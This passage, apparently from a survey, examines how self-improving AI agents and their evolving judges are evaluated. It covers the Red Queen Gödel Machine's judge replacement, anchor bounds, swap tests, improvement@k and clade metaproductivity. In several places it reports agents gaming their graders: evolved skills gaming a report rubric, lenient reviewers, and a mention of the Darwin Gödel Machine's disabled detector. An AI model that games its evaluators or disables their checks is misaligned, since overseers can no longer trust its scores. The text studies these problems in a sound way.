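The gains on the other benchmarks are modest, at between four and five tasks on Verified and fewer than three on Polyglot. All three ELITE runs beat the initial agent on both, so luck in a single run is an unlikely explanation. Results were similar with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, with which ELITE gained 12.3 points on Pro, 8.7 on Verified and 11.3 on Polyglot. However, none of these comparisons gave the initial agent extra attempts. At least one change that ELITE kept in a DeepSeek run added a review stage after each solution, so extra compute per task could account for some of the improvement.

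"Evaluation-free" means that the system uses no task scores, but it still depends on evaluators. When Ren and colleagues removed the fixed checks, average scores fell to 59.4% on Pro, 51.3% on Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot, below the initial agent's on all three. These checks are scripts that run the new code instead of reading a description of it, so they supply outside evidence, but only about whether the agent functions at all.

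They also tried a version that scored all seven candidates on 30 Pro tasks in every generation and kept the best one. It reached 91.7% on Pro, ahead of ELITE, but only 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. This version was run only once, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that selecting by a benchmark score helps most on that benchmark.

ELITE succeeded even though its central decisions are in-band, which seems to conflict with the sign-up page experiment. It probably succeeded because the initial agent had obvious defects, such as a tool that didn't report errors, and fixing those usually helps. The agent in the sign-up experiment also made its best edits first. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first accepted update raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added only 5 points in total, and two of them lowered the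 score. Both had passed the fixed checks, and Ren and colleagues found the declines only when they ran the benchmark afterwards.

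## Letting evaluators evolve alongside agents

A fixed evaluator keeps scores comparable, but it can stop being useful while the agent is still changing. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a search in which a fixed model reviewer judged the papers of an evolving writing agent. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, although only half of the human-written papers in the same data set carry an "accept" label. Its decisions could therefore no longer show which of two writers was better.

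Some work, such as a research paper or a new proof, also has no test suite to run. But there are collections of papers with accept-or-reject decisions and proofs with human grades, so researchers can measure how good a reviewer or grader is even where they can't directly measure the writer. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore tests judges on labelled cases, then uses the best judge to score work that has no labels.

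In *DUET*, Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) add that a stronger agent makes subtler mistakes, so a grader that was good enough for early versions may miss the errors of later ones. They measured how often a grader and the benchmark's own evaluator preferred the same one of two financial reports. Improving the grader while the agent stayed fixed raised agreement only from 67.9% to 68.8%. When the agent evolved too, agreement reached 75.0%, which suggests that the grader learned from seeing new kinds of mistakes.

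### Why scores from different judges don't mix

Suppose a lenient judge accepts 30 of writer A's 40 papers. A stricter judge then takes over and accepts 3 of A's next 10. Writer B arrives later, and the stricter judge accepts 5 of B's 10 papers. Pooling the records gives A 33 out of 50, or 66%, against 50% for B. But the stricter judge accepted only 30% of A's papers and 50% of B's, so the pooled score wrongly ranks A above B.

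Switching to a more lenient judge would make the standard drift, and this drift can reinforce itself when a system chooses its own judges. Chen and colleagues describe a "self-confirming loop", in which a generator and an evaluator with the same weights share errors, so the evaluator rewards confident mistakes. They consider it an open question whether improving the evaluator with the same kind of loop stabilises the system or compounds its bias.

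### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its judge

The system takes its name from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, on which a species must keep adapting because its competitors do. Each version in its archive is a workspace that holds task agents, evaluators and a meta agent that edits them all. A run consists of epochs, and within an epoch the judge stays the same:

1. **Freezing.** The system freezes one judge for each kind of work that needs one. This judge grades every version's output until the epoch ends.
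2. **Search.** The system either edits a stored version to make a child or scores a stored version on one task. Since every child contains evaluators as well as task agents, the search also produces challengers for the judge's place. The system scores them on the anchor, a fixed set of cases with trusted labels.
3. **Replacement.** At a checkpoint, the system compares the judge with its challengers by their best-belief scores on the anchor, the cautious estimate that penalises short records. The highest score wins, and a tie keeps the current judge.
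4. **Erasure.** After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge. It keeps the results of ordinary tests, the anchor results, and the papers, proofs or programs themselves.
5. **Re-scoring on demand.** The new judge grades the stored output of an old version only if the search returns to that version.

Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if the new judge had to redo every earlier score at every checkpoint, the total number of rescorings would stay below twice the number of evaluations, or 24,576 for a run of 12,288. With a checkpoint after each evaluation, it could reach about 75 million.

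The meta agent can rewrite the task agents, the judges and its own instructions. It can't change the language model, the data splits, the replacement rule, the checkpoint schedule, the spending limits, or the code that runs the search and records the scores. The system therefore still has a fixed evaluator, which scores the judges, and the judges score the agents.

Erasing old scores when the judge is replaced clearly affects the search. Without erasure, the ranking of versions after a replacement stayed very close to the old one (a rank correlation of at least 0.90), because the old scores outweighed the new judge's. It is less clear whether erasure also leads to better judges. In an ablation with a smaller model, the evolved reviewer agreed with 95.0% of anchor labels with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of error of about 10 points.

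### How much accuracy a replacement can lose

The anchor limits how far a bad replacement can set the system back. Let Q(e) be the accuracy that judge e would have if the system checked it on every anchor case, and let b(e) be the system's estimate. Suppose that no estimate is off by more than η. Since the new judge takes over only if b(new) > b(old),

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η > b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

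The factor of 2 arises because the estimate may overstate the new judge's accuracy by η and understate the old judge's by η. With η = 0.03, for example, an old judge with a true accuracy of 0.80 might get an estimate of 0.77, and a new judge with a true accuracy of 0.75 might get 0.78. The system would then promote the worse judge and lose 0.05 in true accuracy, which is within the limit of 2η = 0.06.

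Over n replacements, the possible loss depends on whether the system keeps its estimates. If it stores one estimate for each judge and never revises it, every new judge must beat the stored estimate of the last, so b(e₀) < b(e₁) < … < b(eₙ). The same argument then applies to the first and last judges directly:

Q(eₙ) ≥ b(eₙ) − η > b(e₀) − η ≥ Q(e₀) − 2η.

The total loss can't exceed 2η, however many replacements there are.

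If the system instead makes fresh estimates at each checkpoint, the losses can add up. In the example, the promoted judge with a true accuracy of 0.75 might now get an estimate of 0.72, and a challenger with a true accuracy of 0.70 could displace it with an estimate of 0.73. With the stored estimate of 0.78 still in force, that challenger would have had no chance. Each of n fresh comparisons can lose up to 2η, so the limit becomes

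Q(eₙ) ≥ Q(e₀) − 2ηn.

For η = 0.03 and 11 replacements, the worst-case loss is 0.06 with stored estimates and 0.66 with fresh ones. The loss reaches 0.66 only if the errors go in the wrong direction every time, which random errors would rarely do. Fresh estimates also help because a judge that scored well by luck soon loses its inflated score. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lies between the two cases because it keeps anchor results after each replacement and adds to them with later checks.

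The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. Best-belief scores are deliberately pessimistic, and η has to cover that pessimism as well as chance. A judge that is right on 80 of 100 anchor cases scores about 0.725, so if its true accuracy were 0.80, η would have to be at least 0.075. The limit also applies only to accuracy on the anchor cases, not to the judge's performance on other cases.

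### Results for code, papers and proofs

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with HGM-H, which applies the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine to the editable workspaces of *Hyperagents* and keeps its judges fixed. The table gives held-out results for the best agent from each search. The last column compares how many tokens each search had used when it found that agent.

| Task | HGM-H | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Search tokens, relative to HGM-H |
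|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE: 28 long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | 1.4 times as many |
| Polyglot: 166 programming tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% | Fewer |
| Papers accepted by a panel of model reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% | 5.2 times as many |
| Proofs of Olympiad problems, mean score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 4.1 times as many |

The DeepSWE coding scores correspond to 23 and 21 solved tasks. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of 7 or 8 points, and each method had only one search, so a difference of two tasks could easily be luck. On Polyglot, the lead is three tasks out of 166. At equal cost, the two DeepSWE searches had reached similar scores, but HGM-H found nothing better in the rest of its run, while the Red Queen search kept improving.

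It is also doubtful that the evolved code reviewer caused the gain on DeepSWE. The reviewer changed three times before the search produced its best coder and eight times afterwards. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such verdicts give the search almost no signal. Evolving a reviewer may have helped indirectly, because 83% of the accepted code edits changed both roles or code shared by them. An edit meant to improve the reviewer could therefore have improved the coder too.

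In the paper-writing comparison, the large difference in search tokens matters less than it seems, because the Red Queen search had already found a writer with a 38.8% acceptance rate after using about as many tokens as HGM-H. The choice of judges is a bigger concern because one of the four reviewers on the panel came from the Red Queen search. Each writer produced 100 papers, so the figures below are both counts and percentages.

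| Reviewer | HGM-H writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's reviewer prompt | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Published reviewer from *Hyperagents* | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Reviewer evolved by HGM-H | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine's own reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Mean of all four | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| Mean without its own reviewer | 25.7 | 42.0 | 43.7 |

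Removing the system's own reviewer reduces the best writer's advantage from 1.86 times to 1.7 times, and the best Red Queen writer did better than the HGM-H writer with every reviewer, so the gain is not an artefact of one favourable reviewer. Acceptance rates for the same papers ranged from 5% to 86% depending on the reviewer, so the 40.5% figure applies only to this panel.

All four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers, and no human read the papers for the study. The writers worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, and the reviewers judged only the finished text. This in-band evaluation can't show whether a paper's results are true. Some of the edits behind the best writer also have little to do with research. One was an instruction to write longer papers, and another recovered papers that the model had output in the wrong format. Better formatting may account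 for part of the higher acceptance rate.

On proofs, the result depends on which graders are included. Three graders, one of them the system's own, scored each prover on 20 problems. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, ahead of IMO25, a fixed prover designed by people, which averaged 4.07. Without the system's own grader, the averages are 4.03 and 4.08, so the lead disappears. These averages imply that the system's own grader gave its prover about 4.9 and IMO25 about 4.05.

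The grader may favor the prover that evolved under it, or it may be right where the other two are wrong, since it was the most accurate of the graders on proofs with human marks. Only human grades for these proofs could settle that. Even the full-panel lead is smaller than the standard error of about 0.4 on each score, which was calculated as if three grades of the same proof were independent. The advantage over HGM-H is firmer because it remains when the system's own grader is excluded (4.03 against 3.60), though the Red Queen prover also took about four times as many search tokens.

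An ablation with another model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was meant to isolate the effect of replacing the judge used in the search. The full system's prover scored 3.60, compared with 3.05 for a control in which writers and graders could both evolve but the judge stayed fixed. Another run with a fixed judge scored 2.64. The two fixed-judge runs differed by 0.41, not much less than the apparent benefit of 0.55 from replacing the judge, and the 95% intervals overlap heavily.

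The one experiment with repeated searches changed the tasks between epochs, not the judge, adding larger obstacles for a simulated robot that was learning to walk. Over five searches per method, the mean score on a separate jumping task rose from 0.306 to 0.365. This supports changing the objective in stages, but it is not evidence that evolved judges are reliable.

### Correcting leniency towards machine-written papers

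The reviewer that HGM-H evolved accepted 45% of human-written test papers but 64% to 86% of the papers by the three writers. Model reviewers often favour model-written text, and a search anchored only to human-written papers does not select against this bias.

Iacob and colleagues therefore added a pool of machine-written papers. When a new reviewer takes over, the papers that the old reviewer had accepted go into the pool, and later candidates earn credit for rejecting them. A candidate's score becomes

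Q_P = p₊ / 2 + p₋ / 4 + r / 4,

where p₊ is its accuracy on anchor papers that humans accepted, p₋ its accuracy on anchor papers that humans rejected, and r the share of the pool that it rejects. The weights prevent an easy trick. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, the same as one that accepts everything.

The reviewer chosen in this way accepted 32% of the human-written test papers and 29% to 31% of the papers by the two Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on the test papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the HGM-H reviewer. Half of the 100 test papers are labeled "accept", so the accuracy and acceptance rates imply that the old reviewer accepted 38 of those 50 papers and 4 of the other 50, while the new one accepted 31 of the first group and 1 of the second. The new reviewer's acceptance rates for human and machine work are similar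 partly because it is stricter with both than the old one was.

Iacob and colleagues call the new reviewer equally stringent on human and machine-written papers, but its acceptance rates match only when the machine-written papers come from writers in its own search. It accepted only 10% of the HGM-H writer's papers. Equal rates would also be fair only if the machine-written papers were as good as the human ones, and nobody graded them. The method assumes that every paper in the pool is a mistake by the old reviewer, so if the writers become good enough, it will reward reviewers for rejecting good work.

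The pool also weakens the limit on lost accuracy, because the target now changes between epochs. If changing the pool can alter a judge's score by up to δ, the new judge's score on the new target may be as much as 2η + δ below the old judge's score on the old target. The pool has a weight of one quarter, so δ could in principle be as large as 0.25.

### Evolving a metric from ten labelled examples

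The Red Queen Gödel Machine needs a fairly large anchor, such as 100 papers with known decisions. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask how much a system can improve with an anchor of only ten examples. Their method, Double Ratchet, evolves a metric together with an agent's skills, the reusable procedures the agent writes for itself. The metric combines small detectors that each check the output for one kind of drawback, so people can inspect it more easily than a judge that gives only a verdict.

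To keep the metric reliable, the search favours metrics that agree with the ten reference items and also uses consensus over unlabelled outputs. A second anchor, which is not used in the search, serves as an audit. The audit is essential with so few examples. If each item were pass or fail, a detector that guessed at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so a search through a thousand such detectors would probably find one that looks perfect.

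Zhang and colleagues tested the method on programming, database queries and report writing. It retained 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same skill loop achieved with ground truth or, where there was none, the best available rubric. This comparison is a better test of the metric than agreement with its labels, because it measures whether the metric leads to better agents. A figure above 100% could reflect an imperfect comparison rubric, but it may also be noise.

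Removing the safeguards based on the anchor reduced the metric to a vacuous detector, which no longer distinguishes good output from bad. Removing the rules for creating and retiring detectors did not have this effect. The anchor therefore seems to matter more than those rules, and this fits the design of the Red Queen Gödel Machine.

The safeguards still did not stop the evolved skills from gaming the rubric for reports. An independent judge noticed, and adding or changing one detector fixed the metric. A judge that knew the task then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine's disabled detector, someone or something outside the loop had to find the problem.

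### Doing without an anchor

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Red Queen method to a setting without labels, replacing the anchor with observations made during the task. On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office workflows, the adapted method completed 33.7% of tasks, compared with 31.8% for a search with a fixed evaluator. On a banking benchmark, both completed 41.2%. A search that could use the real benchmark scores reached 42.6% on AutomationBench and 56.4% on the banking benchmark. Without an anchor, changing the evaluator brought little or no gain, though the test was small, with only three rounds per task and a fresh start for each.

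Their own system does better by letting the evaluator use tools to inspect files and application records instead of relying on the agent's account. It completed 37.0% of the office workflows and 49.5% of the banking tasks. Freezing the evaluator's instructions and procedures lowered these rates by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Keeping them adjustable but removing the new inspections lowered the rates by 2.7 and 3.5 points. The differences are close to the variation between runs, but removing the inspections had the larger effect, as expected from the ceiling on in-band judges.

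Gao and colleagues are more optimistic about evolving a grader without labels. Their method, DUET, updates the grader in odd rounds and the agent in even ones, which makes it easier to tell which of them caused a change in results. The updates use no labels, but DUET normally uses a labelled validation set at the end to choose which versions to keep. A variant that ran for a fixed number of rounds without this set did about as well.

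Over three runs, DUET's agents scored higher on all four benchmarks than agents from two methods with a fixed grader. The lead over the better of the two ranged from 1.5 to 4.7 points. Some of that lead must come from parts of DUET other than its evolving grader, because a version that kept the benchmark's own evaluator fixed also beat both methods when they used that evaluator. The version with an evolving grader did better than the fixed version on two benchmarks, worse on one and equally well on the last. An evolved grader may therefore be a workable substitute where no reference evaluator exists.

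The grader did not improve automatically, however. On financial reports, when DUET took training tasks in turn instead of favouring those whose scores had recently changed, the grader's agreement with the reference evaluator fell from 67.9% to 62.7%. The agent's own score still rose from 92.8% to 95.9%. An agent can evidently improve while its grader gets worse, and detecting this requires a separate set of labelled cases.

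### What an anchor cannot show

An anchor can't measure quality beyond its labels. A reviewer with a perfect score on past conference decisions has learned to reproduce those decisions, including the mistakes. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a reviewer that is always right scores 90% and is replaced by one that matches more of the labels. Iacob and colleagues accept that even a good anchor limits judges to its own boundary between good and bad, and that further gains have to come from additional objectives, such as the pool.

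Cases outside the anchor's range are a more immediate problem, because an evolving agent keeps producing them. DeepSWE shows that a better anchor score can mean little for such cases. Over the first three replacements, the code reviewer's anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.22, but the reviewers still accepted nearly every patch from the search. The rejected patches in the anchor came from other models and were near misses, passing 91% of their tests on average, so they may have been quite different from the evolving coder's failures.

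The last reviewer, with an anchor score of 0.48, was the first to separate good patches from bad ones. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for its predecessors, but its acceptance of correct patches also fell, from 89% to 47%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failing and correct patches, rose from 0.52 to 0.64, where 0.50 is chance.

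Selection makes a grader's errors matter more than its anchor accuracy suggests. Suppose a grader rejects 95% of bad proofs on the anchor. If a prover writes 100 bad proofs and the system keeps whatever passes, it keeps about five, all wrongly accepted. Further edits that build on those five can produce more proofs of the same kind. The anchor score stays at 95% because none of these proofs is in the anchor.

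People could label a sample of the agents' current output at each checkpoint and add it to the anchor. This would test judges on current work, and the labels would replace the assumption behind the pool that every old acceptance was a mistake. The labeling would take human time in every epoch, and the system would have to rescore all earlier judges on the enlarged anchor before comparing them with new ones.

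Even an anchor with accurate, up-to-date labels doesn't test whether the question is still worth asking. Chen and colleagues use the term "frame lock-in" for a loop that remains honest and stable while it optimises something no longer worth optimising. For example, a paper reviewer might keep agreeing with human experts about which papers in a field are sound long after the field has stopped being useful. Someone outside the loop has to notice frame lock-in because, unlike failures such as a loss of variety, it doesn't show up in the quantities the loop already tracks.

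## Measuring whether agents get better at improving themselves

To show that an agent has become better at improving agents, an evaluator must show that the revised editing procedure U′ achieves a larger gain than the old procedure U with the same starting agent a and budget B, that is, G(U′, a, B) > G(U, a, B). An evaluator can score every agent correctly without showing this.

### Why task scores can't settle the question

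Even the full learning curve that Ren and colleagues ask studies to report can't show what produced the gains. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that the agent and its editing procedure change together in an ordinary run, so each procedure edits only the agents that exist at that moment.

In their example, agents A and B both score zero. Any procedure would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8, perhaps because B has one fault that is easy to fix. If the old procedure modified A and the new one modified B, the new one would look better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. Conversely, a better procedure may produce smaller gains because its agent is already close to the benchmark's maximum. Extending the run doesn't help, because each new round still pairs one procedure with one agent. The proof assumes that an agent's state fully determines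 its procedure, which is not exactly true of real systems, but loops that edit themselves come close.

A swap test compares an agent's old and new self-improvement procedures. Researchers make two copies of one starting agent, then let the old procedure improve one copy and the new procedure improve the other, with the same budget for each. They then score the resulting agents on tasks that were not used in the search. The copies must start out identical, because agents with equal scores can still differ.

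Many studies run the whole self-improvement loop twice, once with an editable improvement procedure and once with a frozen one. The comparison shows whether letting the procedure change is worthwhile over a run. But the two runs soon work on different agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the procedure's effect.

Swap tests are rare. Chen and colleagues audited 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim a better improvement procedure, 23 report some related comparison, but only four report a swap test with a matched budget. The newer procedure did better in three of the four. In one of these, MetaRSI, the updated procedure added 7.2 points to a copy of the starting system, while the original added 4.9. The fourth is STOP, a 2024 program that improves its own code for improving code. Its revised version helped when it ran on GPT-4 but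 not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

### Improvement@k

*Hyperagents* puts a number on the ability of a meta agent, the part that proposes changes. Zhang and colleagues freeze a meta agent M, let it generate k new task agents from a starting task agent A, and measure how much the best one gains:

imp@k(M, A) = max over A′ of Score(A′) − Score(A),

where A′ ranges over the k generated agents. Taken literally, the formula picks the agent with the highest test score and would therefore reward luck. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues choose the agent by its validation score and then report its test score. Suppose A scores 0.30 on the test, and M generates three agents with validation scores of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.50 and test scores of 0.42, 0.48 and 0.52. The second agent wins on validation, so imp@3 is 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18. Picking by test score would have given 0.22.

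A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains both a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent may rewrite all of it. In the deliberately simple first version, the task agent calls a language model once, and the meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 iterations on two kinds of task at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test.

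They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent frozen at its first version | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive: each new agent replaces the last | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
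| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

On paper review, the difference between 0.0 and 0.710 greatly exaggerates how much reviewing skill the full system gained. The initial agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an interface failure and not a lack of reviewing ability. With only two possible answers, tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The frozen meta agent was still clearly a poor editor, since it usually failed to fix the format in 100 iterations.

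The robot results are more informative because the frozen version did make progress on that task but still finished well behind the full system. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant on either task. An editable meta agent may therefore replace some human engineering without yet surpassing it.

**Moving the meta agent to a new domain.** Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five runs and gave it an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. A grader gives each solution one of four grades, and its score is the share that match human experts' grades. With the meta agent frozen, the transferred hyperagents had a median imp@50 of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the initial hyperagent.

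Chen and colleagues object that this experiment moved the task agent together with the meta agent, so either could have caused the gain. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* addresses this objection by moving each agent separately.

| Part transferred | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
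| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first and third rows form a swap test, with the same starting task agent and different meta agents. The worst run with an evolved meta agent scored 0.55, while the best run with the initial one scored 0.13, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to general tools that the evolved meta agents had built. One tracks scores across generations, and another stores notes about which changes worked and which went too far.

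The budget was equal in steps but not necessarily in tokens, and a meta agent that consults its notes may use more tokens per step. In *Predict Before You Modify*, matching tokens greatly reduced the forecasting system's advantage. Extra tokens alone probably can't explain a difference as large as 0.62, but the gain per token could be much less impressive.

The format problem affects this experiment too, since the initial grader also scored 0.0 for giving answers in the wrong form. Choosing one of the four valid grades at random would be right a quarter of the time, which alone would give an imp@50 of about 0.25. A competent model that gave valid grades would presumably score much higher without further improvement. The evolved meta agents had already met the same problem in paper review, and part of what they carried over may be the habit of checking the output format.

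Fixing the format by hand and then measuring imp@50 would separate these explanations. The closest available evidence is a run that started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-built grader that already gives valid answers. A transferred meta agent, which could now also edit itself, raised the grader's test score from 0.670 to 0.700 in 200 iterations, a difference of three tasks out of 100. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks that guided the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. These gains are much smaller than 0.62, as expected with a better starting point. There was no comparable run with the initial meta agent, so this one doesn't show how much the transferred agent contributed.

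**Limits of the measure.** Improvement@k depends heavily on the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it treats a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 the same as a rise from 0.0 to 0.1, although the first is usually harder. It also measures only how well a meta agent produces better task agents. A meta agent could do this well and still be unable to produce a better meta agent, which self-improvement would need to keep compounding.

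To test whether improvements compound, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system, with its meta agent editable again, on Olympiad grading for 200 iterations. It reached 0.640 when started from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when started from the initial one. The difference is not significant, so the transferred hyperagents' large head start had mostly disappeared. Possible reasons are that the initial system improved its own meta agent along the way and that both runs were approaching a ceiling, since ProofAutoGrader scores only 0.670. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

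Averaging over several starting points makes this kind of measure less dependent on any one of them. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, do this for a "meta-skill", a set of instructions and scripts that an agent follows when it improves other skills. Their meta score is

meta score(m) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ [S(s*_q) − S(s_q)],

where Q is a set of skills to improve, s_q is the starting version of skill q, s*_q is the version that meta-skill m produces, and S is the average reward on that skill's tasks. After the agent had used the meta-skill to refine itself, the skills it produced passed 60.7% of the trials on 83 tasks, compared with 55.9% for the unrefined version and 56.4% for skills written by people. The gain from refinement is equivalent to about four tasks, so it is much less dramatic than the result in *Hyperagents*, but the starting skills here were not failing on format.

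### Clade metaproductivity

Improvement@k requires a separate experiment for every meta agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates an agent's potential during the search, from how its descendants perform. Wang and colleagues borrow the word "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, as

CMP(a) = E[U(best agent in the clade of a when the search ends)],

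where U is an agent's true success rate and "best" means the one that the final selection rule would pick. Nobody can know this value during a search, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by pooling every test result in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade).

Suppose an initial agent R has two children, X and Y, and each of these has two children of its own. Every agent has attempted ten tasks.

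| Agent | Own successes | Pooled successes in its clade |
|---|---|---|
| R | 4 of 10 | 38 of 70 (0.54) |
| X | 8 of 10 | 15 of 30 (0.50) |
| X's children | 4 and 3 of 10 | 0.40 and 0.30 |
| Y | 5 of 10 | 19 of 30 (0.63) |
| Y's children | 7 and 7 of 10 | 0.70 and 0.70 |

X has the best score in the family, but both its children score much worse. A search that always built on the top scorer would edit X again. A search that ranked agents by pooled success would favour Y and its children, because X then falls below even R. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine adds some randomness to this choice, so an agent with few results can still be chosen.

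Sakana AI, among others, assumes that better coders are also better self-improvers. To test this, Wang and colleagues measured how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants. In the search trees of two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44, so an agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its descendants' best scores. Noisy scores weaken any correlation, so measurement error may explain some of this mismatch.

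The pooled estimate predicted better in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's own trees, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid using the answer to predict itself, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant. Both correlations give more weight to predictions based on more test results. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation is 0.51, not far above the 0.41 and 0.44 for agents' own scores. The two measures were also calculated in different trees, and calculating both in the same tree would show more clearly which predicts better.

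Pooling descendants' results can also hide an outstanding descendant. If one descendant passes 9 of 10 tasks and five others pass 2 of 10 each, their pooled rate is 19 of 60, or 0.32. The Huxley-Gödel Machine partly corrects this by testing promising agents more often. If the best descendant passes 54 of 60 tasks and the others' results stay the same, the pooled rate rises to 64 of 110, or 0.58.

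**The link to the Gödel machine.** Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the true CMP could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that:

- only the final agent's performance counts;
- an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before;
- searching for proofs costs nothing, and the machine knows how performance depends on the agent;
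- the budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

In this setting, the machine compares its current version with one proposed child and keeps one of them. All later versions descend from the one it keeps, so the expected quality of the final agent equals that version's CMP. The optimal decision is therefore to keep the version with the higher CMP, or the parent if they tie.

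The theorem explains why CMP is a sensible target, but it applies to CMP's true value and does not bound the error of the pooled estimate. It also assumes away much of what makes the original Gödel machine difficult, especially the time the machine spends searching for proofs.

A more basic problem with using CMP to measure self-improvement is that it predicts how good an agent's descendants will become but doesn't isolate how well the agent edits. Suppose two agents have the same editing procedure but one has much better tools. Its descendants inherit those tools and will probably score higher, so its CMP is higher too. That makes it a good choice of parent but not a better editor, because the two agents have the same U and differ only in a.

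Zhang and colleagues used a related score to choose which hyperagents to transfer, but subtracted the ancestor's own performance:

growth(i) = average over descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d(i, j),

where α is an agent's score and d(i, j) is the number of generations between i and j. In the family above, growth is −0.27 for X and +0.12 for Y. The subtraction removes the advantage of a high starting score but introduces another bias. If X scored 8 out of 10 partly by luck, its children would tend to score lower even if its edits did no harm. A weak ancestor also has more room for growth. Growth and CMP are both useful for deciding where to search next, but a claim about the editing procedure still needs a swap test.

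### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test on AIDE², their system for rewriting research agents. They call it the ignition test, because they expect self-improvement to accelerate only if the agents it produces are better at running the loop than the agent that ran it before. With g as the grade of the best agent at the end of a run, the comparison is

g(new agent runs the loop) − g(old agent runs the loop).

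Srikanth and colleagues compared version 47, the best agent AIDE² had found in its first 50 steps, with AIDE_human, the human-built agent that had run the loop until then. Each agent had 50 steps to improve version 47, and they repeated this three times per agent. The average final grade was 0.780 when version 47 ran the loop and 0.782 when AIDE_human did.

Version 47 reached its final range after about 20 steps and AIDE_human after about 40. Needing half as many steps would be valuable, but Srikanth and colleagues judge the evidence inconclusive for both speed and final grade. Each agent was run only three times. By the sample-size formula of Zeng and colleagues, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take 63 runs per agent, and each run would last about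 four days at the pace of the original experiment.

The benchmark may also have been unable to distinguish the two. The original run, which AIDE_human drove throughout, ended at 0.778. If grades on these tasks level off around 0.78, a better improver could reach that level sooner but would have little room to finish with a higher grade.

A tie with AIDE_human is not a poor result, since that agent took two years of human work. The test measures whether version 47 can beat a strong replacement, which is harder than improving on the agent that started the run. Putting the initial agent in charge of the same loop would test for that improvement and might reveal a difference large enough to detect. Srikanth and colleagues also compared the arms only on the grade used for selection. They say a full test would need more runs and a check of each final agent on outside benchmarks, which they consider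 too expensive.

### RSI Bench and the claim that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived

Instead of testing one loop, developers can test whether AI models have the skills that such a loop would need. In December 2026, the AI company Scale released a benchmark for this purpose. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks in ten areas of AI research, including choosing training data, designing model architectures and speeding up inference. Each task starts from a working baseline. An agent can run experiments for up to 12 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor and check its progress with a validation script. A hidden test then scores what it submits:

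score = 100 × (result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline).

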